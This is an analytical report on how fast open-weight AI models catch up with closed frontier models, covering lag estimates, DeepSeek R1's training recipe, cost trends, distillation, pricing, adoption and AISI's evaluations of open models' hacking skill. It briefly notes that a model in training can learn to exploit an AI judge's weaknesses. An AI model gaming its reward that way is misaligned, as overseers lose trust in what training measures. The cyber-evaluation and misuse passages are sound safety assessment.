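The longest well-documented lag is for GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) examines how other organizations matched it. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but did not release its weights. Meta was the first to replicate GPT-3 and share the result, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022, after 23 months.

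Even then, researchers had to ask Meta for permission to download the largest version. In November 2022, thirty months after GPT-3, Cottier was 90% confident that no model that anyone could freely download was clearly better than GPT-3. The lag was 7, 23 or more than 30 months, depending on whether the rival model had to be open and whether it had to be better.

The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was money, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. Cottier estimated that computing cost about $49 million for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and about $6 million for OPT-175B. Chips had become more efficient, and free software for training large models had appeared. EleutherAI, an independent research group, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by then. Large companies already had the computers and engineers but were slow to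 recognize how useful a model like GPT-3 would be.

In November 2024, TIME reported on another Epoch study led by Cottier, which found that the best open models were about a year behind. The lag seems to have fallen from about two years to one, and then to three or four months by 2025, though the last drop is partly due to a change of method. Epoch's October 2025 average of 3.5 months also covers 2023 and 2024, the years for which the earlier study found a lag of about a year.

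Faster progress at the frontier explains more of the fall in the lag. The best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Models that did not use step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gap takes 16 months to cross. At the later rate of 14 points a year, it takes seven months. The lag can therefore halve even if open-weight models get no closer to closed ones in capability.

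Analysts disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk since then. The forum analysis found that it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that uses Artificial Analysis scores, shows that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, fell as low as 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and stood at 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

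DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out only 25 days apart, but a trend in the lag of open-weight models will tend to slope down if it starts from V3 and up if it starts from R1. So neither trend is good evidence of a lasting change.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag grows and shrinks in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve models, such as training them to reason, and jumps ahead. Competitors then work out what it did and close the gap. Cloutier and colleagues also claim that each catch-up takes about half as long as the one before. Open-weight developers took eight and a half months to catch up on reasoning models, then 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, the first closed model of the period when AI agents became reliable, and six months to match GPT-5.2.

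The cycles are easy to see in Epoch's data, but the halving is doubtful. It rests on three periods that the researchers defined afterwards, and six months is about 70% of eight and a half, not half. On Epoch's index, open-weight models took 220, 286, 243 and 240 days to match o1, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which is roughly flat. Kimi K3 then matched GPT-5.2 Pro after 217 days and GPT-5.3 Codex after 161, which might be the start of a decline or the effect of one unusually good model.

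The lag in months clearly fell between 2022 and 2025 and has fluctuated since then without an obvious trend. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated a narrowing trend to predict that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

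## Why do AI developers lose exclusivity within months?

Open-weight models have taken about seven months on average to match a closed model that led the field. Rivals learn how to build a similar model by reading published research, running their own experiments and hiring staff, and training one keeps getting cheaper. Some may also train on a closed model's answers, and someone could steal its weights.

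A developer that keeps its model's weights private loses exclusivity in two steps. First, a rival builds an equally good model, which adds a supplier. The public can download the capability only after the second step, when such a rival releases its model's weights. A company that has released weights before can decide not to do so again.

### Ideas and the people who carry them

OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as typical of the leading developers and says that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies.

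Secrecy cannot hide that a method works, and others try harder once they know something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew its broad design but not the details. Within seven months, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and may have used about half as much computing. The paper also repeats hearsay that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's method for training reasoning models within two weeks of its announcement. If true, this would mean that well-equipped rivals needed very little beyond the announcement.

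Staff moves probably help the leaders at least as much as the followers. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but the richest developers also hire from everyone else. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes researchers in Silicon Valley discussing technical secrets with friends after work and Chinese developers deliberately building on each other's published models.

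### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The model solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that o1 wrote out a long chain of thought before answering and had learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It published a few example chains of thought but hid the ones o1 produced for users, partly for "competitive advantage".

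*o1 a technical primer* notes that outsiders could tell from OpenAI's announcement which general approach worked and that more computing would improve it. They did not know the company's exact algorithm or which problems and rewards it had used.

DeepSeek already had most of the other ingredients. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), the company had developed them gradually during 2024, including an attention mechanism that saves memory and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO that uses little compute. In December it released DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. Epoch thinks most of the difficulty is in getting a good base model, because reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reinforce if the model rarely gets anything right.

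DeepSeek still had to find a recipe that turned V3 into a reasoning model, and it published that recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave the base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it only for being correct and for using the required format. They skipped the usual first step of training on worked examples. They also avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning, because the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GRPO scored each answer against the others:

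score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer scores +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further stages of training, and the final R1 scored 79.8%.

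DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six.

By DeepSeek's figures, training R1 and the V3 model it was built on cost a little under $6 million. The final training of V3 took 2.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, worth $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1 at $294,000, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. But the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) excludes earlier research and experiments from its figure. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the V3 project ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

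Even a few such experiments can use a lot of computing time. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, reports testing four values of one setting, the learning rate, in one stage of training. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four trials together took about 37,000 chip-hours.

R1 still took less computing than its rivals. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that V3 used about a tenth as many chip-hours as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and performed as well or better. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about ten times as much computing as R1, though it calls this number speculative. R1 is therefore good evidence that an experienced team with thousands of chips can reinvent a method in four months once someone else has shown that it works, though it does little to show that anyone with $6 million could have done so.

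### How falling costs shorten a lead

Even a developer with no new ideas can catch up eventually, because training a model to a given level keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips delivered twice as much computing per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost each year by a factor of about

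2^(1/2) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 3.6

Actual prices fell at a similar rate. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of 3.8 a year. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match the language model GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 cost, which implies a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year.

Pilz and colleagues build a simple model around this trend. They distinguish an access effect, by which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, by which every developer gets a better model for the same money. If budgets stay constant and everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level is

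wait in years = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

If the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford to match the leader's current model after ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years, or 25 months. By then the leader, still spending the same amount, can train a model that would have cost ten times its budget at the start, so the follower is as far behind as before.

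The table shows how the wait in months changes with the follower's budget and the speed at which costs fall.

| Follower's share of the leader's budget | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| One tenth | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| One hundredth | 50 | 24 | 13 |

The actual wait of about seven months is much shorter than the model predicts for a developer with a tenth of the budget when costs fall threefold a year. One explanation is that costs fall much faster. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, suggests a factor of about sixty a year, which would give a wait of nearly seven months. This is weak confirmation, because the fast fall in catch-up costs and the short lag may both reflect the same cases of developers catching up. Commenters also point out that reasoning models move some of the cost from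 training to running the model, so training costs alone no longer measure what a capability costs.

Growing budgets also shorten the wait. If the leader and the follower both double their spending every year, the follower in the example needs 15 months instead of 25. But if only the leader increases its spending, its lead grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. A follower with a flat budget would wait 25 months to match such a leader's current capability, and 40 months to match the capability the leader will reach a year from now.

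The performance effect matters less when accuracy on a task is close to its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can't improve accuracy much further, and other developers catch up.

### Distillation, theft and leaks

American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese ones of distillation, here meaning training on the answers of closed models without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was using distillation to train its next models and hiding it in new ways, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood also listed Google and xAI among the accusers. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios accused foreign companies of distillation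 on an industrial scale, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The accusers have a commercial interest in restricting their competitors, but several say they detected the activity on their own systems.

Mahmood calls R1 the first widely publicised case of distillation. DeepSeek says the training data for V3, R1's base model, came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, but DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of that training. The large gain on AIME came during reinforcement learning, when the model practised on problems rather than copying answers. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, distillation may have helped prepare the base model but does not explain most of the improvement in reasoning.

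Estimates of how much distillation helps vary widely. Epoch AI guesses, on limited evidence, that it can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller open models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) calls distillation helpful but far from the main cause of Chinese AI progress. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that distillation from closed American models contributed to Kimi K3 to a relatively small degree at most.

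Suppose distillation cuts a follower's costs fourfold, so that a tenfold disadvantage becomes 2.5-fold. By the formula above, this shortens the wait from 25 months to 10 if costs fall threefold a year, and from about 7 months to 3 if they fall sixtyfold. Losing access to closed models could therefore delay a follower by four months to more than a year. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because followers can also learn from open-weight models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, mostly for the smaller independent companies.

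Theft would shorten the lag most, since whoever steals the weights has the finished model. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or terrorist groups may try to steal them. A leak has the same effect. In early 2023, Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. But nobody has shown that theft produced any of the leading open-weight models, and R1 suggests that a capable rival does not need to steal weights.

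### Can a developer with a tenth of the computing keep up?

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI examined whether developers with far less computing can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. To make up for such a gap, a smaller developer needs an advantage that helps it more than it helps the leaders.

Epoch doubts that smaller developers invent better methods faster. They have reason to take risks on ideas that save computing, but testing ideas also requires a lot of computing, and OpenAI and Google made many of the most important discoveries. Copying is easier, but a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights. Only distillation clearly favours the follower,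 and Epoch expects it to narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

A related Epoch AI study looked at how companies divide their computing. A follower that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and be able to use a larger share of its computing for final training runs. MiniMax did use a larger share for final runs, but Z.ai did not, and at both companies these runs took up less than half of the research computing.

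Epoch concludes that developers with a tenth of the computing power probably can't catch up with the frontier, though a breakthrough could change that. They could still trail by only months, because a follower can reach each level of capability soon after the leader without ever taking the lead. The model of Pilz and colleagues predicts this pattern when the gap in budgets stays the same.

### From the data centre to a gaming computer

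A model that anyone can download may still be too large for most people to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that frontier models were 6 to 12 months ahead of open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024.

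The lag averaged between 6 and 7.5 months on the three measures based on test scores, but more than 12 months when people compared the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Epoch warns that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the longer figure may be closer to what users experience. Epoch also assumed fairly short texts, but reasoning models write much longer ones, which take up memory the model itself would otherwise use.

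The finding is more than a year old, and the best open-weight models have become much larger. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even with the compression that Epoch assumed, the model's weights would need about 1,500 gigabytes, the memory of 47 such cards. A company can rent that much hardware, but few people have it at home. Home users therefore still depend on someone making a smaller model that is nearly as good.

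### What slows followers down?

The most obvious obstacle is access to chips. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's problem was these bans, not a lack of money. An analyst who has spoken to most of the leading Chinese developers says in a PodRocket listing that these companies are short of resources and have no immediate way to train on the scale of the large American companies. Smuggled chips, rented computing and better Chinese chips could all ease the shortage, but Epoch expects the gap in computing to stay wide for two or three years.

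Reinforcement learning is another difficulty for followers. DeepSeek could train R1 on mathematics because a computer can check an answer almost instantly. It used the method much less for software engineering, where each check took too long, and R1 improved little on V3 there. Newer models learn by working in simulated workplaces, called environments, which are expensive to build. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle most in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where developers can't find much public training material. But this advantage also erodes. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes how leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and data, which followers later buy at a steep discount.

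The MIT researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that the leading developers' advantage is shrinking because so much progress now comes from further training of existing models. Others think these later stages of training protect the leaders. Both views could be right if further training is cheap for skills that a computer can check but expensive for other skills.

Leading developers can also keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Rivals cannot distill a withheld model or test their own models against it. The developer can also use it to speed up its own research. Epoch considers this speedup modest so far but expects it to grow.

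### What if the leading developers stopped releasing weights?

According to Lambert, all the open-weight models discussed as rivals to the frontier in the year to February 2026 came from China, whereas earlier ones had nearly always come from Meta. If Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba stopped releasing their best models, the existing weights would remain available but fall steadily further behind the frontier. The companies could still sell access to newer models, so closed developers would continue to face competition, but people who wanted to run a frontier-level model themselves would have to wait for someone else to release one.

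On December 3, 2026, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka's figures. Without the Chinese releases, the open-weight lag would therefore have been nearly three months longer, and it might have been longer still because American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

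Some of these companies will probably stop releasing their models' weights, because training costs keep rising and anyone can use downloaded weights without paying the developer. Mark Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that open AI was the way forward, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing others. The PodRocket analyst also finds large companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance more cautious about safety and security.

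But companies also move from closed models to open ones. Baidu was committed to closed models until DeepSeek's success led it to release an open one. A developer behind the frontier may gain more from attention and wide use than from selling a second-best closed model. Lambert expects governments to support open-weight models because they are the only realistic way for most countries to start building their own AI. Nvidia, Google and Arcee AI are also releasing American open-weight models.

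One company is enough to keep strong weights available. Suppose five developers could each release a leading model, and each has a 70% chance of stopping within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.7⁵, or 17%. But their decisions are not independent, since a single order from the Chinese government could stop most of the current leaders at once. It still seems unlikely that all strong releases will end within a year, but it is quite possible that the best one or two developers will stop, which could add months to the lag.

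### What do downloaded weights pass on?

Model weights are a finished product, unlike the German chemical patents, which left American firms with years of work to do. The weights already reflect what the developer learned about data and training, so someone who downloads them can use the capability the same day without understanding how the developer produced it. Downloading weights is most like buying a transistor, except that the user can also copy the weights for free.

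The recipient of a model's weights does not learn from them how to build the next model, because they don't include the training data, the code or the results of failed experiments. Lambert notes that the open-weight world has plenty of strong models but lacks good recipes for the later stages of training. Even the Olmo 3 team, which wrote its own recipe, had to run new experiments to find the right settings for each base model, because researchers lack a good theory of how to choose those settings.

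Weights help a developer that already has some expertise, because it can train them further or use the model's answers to train another model. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models may be easier to distill from than closed ones because developers can modify them. With R1, DeepSeek also published a detailed account of its method, much as Bell published its course on transistors. A company that downloads only the weights depends on the original developer for the next advance. If it can also reproduce the method, it may become a rival.

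## Do prices and use change when an open-weight model catches up?

When an open-weight model catches up with a closed one, that level of capability usually becomes much cheaper, as a medicine does when generics arrive. But the closed developer tends to keep its price, and many of its customers stay.

The price falls because anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and sell access to the model. These sellers, known as hosts, pay nothing for the weights, so competition should push their prices toward the cost of computing. Only the developer and its licensed partners can sell a closed model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, report that customers could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 hosts but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was available through five services, all at the same price.

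A host can enter faster than a generic drug company because it needs no approval and no factory. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models, had listed 27 hosts by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. An open-weight release allows hosts to compete but does not guarantee that they will. On OpenRouter, 137 open-weight models had a single host, and only 14 had ten or more.

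Hosts of the same weights also charge very different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a host cuts its price for a model by 10%, use of the model on that host rises only slightly more than 10%. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable, a price cut should increase use far more. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some may limit the length of text or run the model at lower numerical precision. The FDA checks that a generic drug works like the original, but customers must judge for themselves whether a host runs a model properly.

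### Cheap models with a small share

Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Companies charge for AI by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, or 87% less. Weighted by use, the open models scored about 90% as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Yet open models handled only 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue.

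Qwen 235B, an open-weight model, scored 75% on the GPQA benchmark, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It also cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. Nagle and Yue simulated what would happen if customers switched whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. In the simulation, average prices fell by about 70%, which would save customers $24.8 billion a year in a market estimated at $35.1 billion.

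That estimate is very rough. OpenRouter handles about 1% of the market or less, and its customers are probably more willing than most to try open models. Its data also exclude models that people run on their own computers. The calculation leaves out the cost of switching and any benefits that benchmarks don't measure. Some of the saving did not require open models, because newer closed models were also cheaper and better than popular older ones, so the $24.8 billion partly reflects how slowly customers leave old models. Nagle and Yue estimate that without open models, their users would have paid only $0.35 billion to $1.23 billion more.

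### Use shifted in 2026

Open-weight models gained a much larger share of OpenRouter's traffic in 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that the share of tokens handled by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January to 23% in July. A blog post, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts the open-weight share at 69% of the tokens it could classify. On a similar service from Vercel, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

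Larger businesses use open-weight models less, though the models' share is rising there too. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, cites figures from the software company Databricks showing a rise from 7% of tokens in July to 31% in November. Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, found that open models' share of use rose from 11% to 19% over a year, but they received only 4% of spending. Their share of spending is smaller because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

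None of these figures measures how many people use a model. AI agents generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, so a few companies that run many agents can change the shares a lot. OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, nearly five times OpenRouter's total traffic in July.

Open models can also lose share after gaining it. Demirer and colleagues found that their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose to 45% in August 2025, then fell to 25% by December after xAI released a popular closed model for programming. The 45% figure is uncertain, because Nagle and Yue's weekly figures for the same platform that summer never went much above 30%.

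Use of open-weight models mostly added to use of closed models instead of replacing it. According to Taboga, weekly use of the four American companies' closed models on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Similarly, Novo's semaglutide brands in India kept their volume while generics reached new buyers. But demand for AI was growing rapidly anyway, so the OpenRouter figures cannot show how much of the growth open weights caused.

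The most popular open-weight model is not the one closest to the frontier. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash far ahead in tokens used, with Claude Opus 5.5 fourth. Much ordinary work, such as translation, does not need the best model, so a cheap model that is good enough can attract customers without catching up with the frontier.

### Do closed developers cut their prices?

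Prices and use seldom change when an open-weight model catches up. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks and open models in 10.5%. A new closed model usually costs about as much as the one it replaces. American drug companies also tend to keep brand-name prices high after generics arrive.

The price of a fixed level of capability falls. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, while Mozilla puts the fall at about 60-fold in 45 months. The estimates probably differ so much because they use different models and kinds of price. Better chips and algorithms, and competition between closed developers, would have caused some of this fall even without open-weight models.

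Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models can limit what closed developers charge without winning much of the market. This is plausible, because a developer that wants to keep its price has to offer something the cheap open models can't. But nobody can observe what closed models would cost if open ones did not exist.

Prices for open-weight models can also rise. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first such increase for an open model. Other hosts can undercut a raised price only if they can run the model for less.

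### List price and cost per finished task

A low price per token does not necessarily make the work cheap. If a user can recognize a failed attempt and try again, the average cost is

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an open model costs 70% less per token than a closed one but uses twice as many tokens per attempt and succeeds in 60% of attempts instead of 80%. Its cost per finished task is then 0.3 × 2 × (0.8 / 0.6) = 0.8 times that of the closed model, a saving of 20%. The time someone spends checking failed attempts could eliminate that saving.

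Kimi K3 had this problem to a lesser degree. The table shows Taboga's figures for July 2026, including the cost of running all the tests in Artificial Analysis' main index.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of all tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
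| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

Kimi K3's list price was 70% below Fable 5's, but testing it cost only 57% less because it wrote unusually long answers. Its output price was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its tests cost 29% less. The test costs include wrong answers, so they only approximate the cost per finished task, but Kimi K3 and Fable 5 scored within about two points of each other. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models, and Grok 4.5, a slightly weaker closed model, cost about a quarter as much to test.

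So the release of Kimi K3 was more like the arrival of one competitor with a moderate discount than of a dozen generics at once. Within days, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Kimi K3's size makes it expensive to run, so fewer companies probably host it than would host a smaller model, just as fewer companies make injected medicines than pills.

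### Why do customers stay with closed models?

Some customers may be right that the closed model is better. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that public benchmarks miss many of the most impressive improvements in frontier models. Buyers of generic drugs, by contrast, have less reason to worry about quality.

Switching models also takes more work than switching to a generic drug. A company may have written its instructions for one model, connected that model to its software, and built tests around the model's usual behaviour. A patient only has to take a different pill, and American insurers often encourage the change. OpenRouter favours the cheaper hosts of a model by default, but the customer still chooses the model.

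The cost of switching matters less to heavy users. Suppose it costs $100,000 to move to an open model that cuts the bill by 80%. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI recovers the cost in about six weeks, whereas one that spends $20,000 needs more than six years. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

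Banks, hospitals and governments often need a supplier that guarantees security, keeps records and accepts legal liability. A downloaded model has no equivalent of the FDA approval that assures buyers of a generic drug. A company that hosts the model can offer a contract, but some customers also distrust Chinese models. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports Nagle's view that some of this worry is mistaken, because a company that runs an open model on its own servers does not send its data anywhere.

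In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often. The most common difficulties were the cost of computing (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla promotes open models and that its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

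Developers who are already set up to use many models can switch quickly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that several new open models on OpenRouter gained substantial use within weeks and kept it. Uptake may therefore take weeks at a start-up and years at a hospital, even though both gain access to the weights on the same day.

### A generic copies a fixed product

The comparison with medicines fails when closed models improve. A generic remains as good as the original drug because that drug does not change, but an open-weight model that matches today's best closed model may be behind again next month. A few days after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher.

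Drug companies also move patients to newer versions, but they can rarely do it every few months, whereas AI customers routinely move to newer models. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it took most of its use from earlier Sonnets and little from other companies' models. A customer considering an open model also has to ask whether the saving will cover the cost of switching before a better closed model makes them want to switch back.

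This helps explain how closed developers can lose exclusivity over each level of capability within months without losing most of their revenue. They sell the newest level at a high price while hosts compete to sell the older ones. According to Menlo Ventures, the frontier developers' share of business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69% in the year to September 2026, while use of open models also grew.

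### Market share and misuse

These figures measure ordinary adoption. They are a poor measure of misuse, which may take only a few determined people. Ten people who each used 100 million tokens a week would have accounted for less than 0.002% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026. If they had run the model on their own computers, they would not have appeared in the figures.

Most of the obstacles that slow businesses in adopting open-weight models do not apply to people planning crimes. They do not need a support contract, a legal guarantee or approval from a compliance department, and they can tolerate a slow model that sometimes fails. They still need the skill to use the model and enough computing power to run it.

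The computing power needed to run open-weight models is becoming easier to get. Mozilla found that on Artificial Analysis' index, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best one that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and, according to Patience, runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. People without such hardware can rent it.

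An open-weight model is therefore equally available to someone who wants to misuse it whether its market share is 2% or 70%. A person with the necessary skill and hardware can start using it in roughly the time it takes to download the weights.

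## How soon do dangerous capabilities reach open-weight models?

Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skill by roughly four to seven months. Researchers have measured this lag more carefully than for any other dangerous capability, because a computer can check whether a simulated attack worked. There is much less evidence for biology, where checking a result may require a laboratory.

### AISI's tests of hacking skill

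The UK's AI Security Institute ran two kinds of test for its July 2026 study. One was a set of 70 tasks that each require a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest suit a security expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task.

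GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. This was true at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks even at release.

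AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months combines a lag of about four months on short tasks with one of about seven months on long tasks. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it is based on only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step or has trouble sticking to a long plan.

The lag was 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It has probably shrunk since then, but the newer estimate is based on only two models. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, so it may have slightly underestimated what they can do.

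The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved some narrow tasks every time, at a cost per task of $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. The real costs may differ, because these figures use the developers' advertised prices and AISI ran the open-weight models on other services. But for the price of one attempt with Opus, someone could make dozens with DeepSeek, which partly makes up for a lower success rate.

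### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

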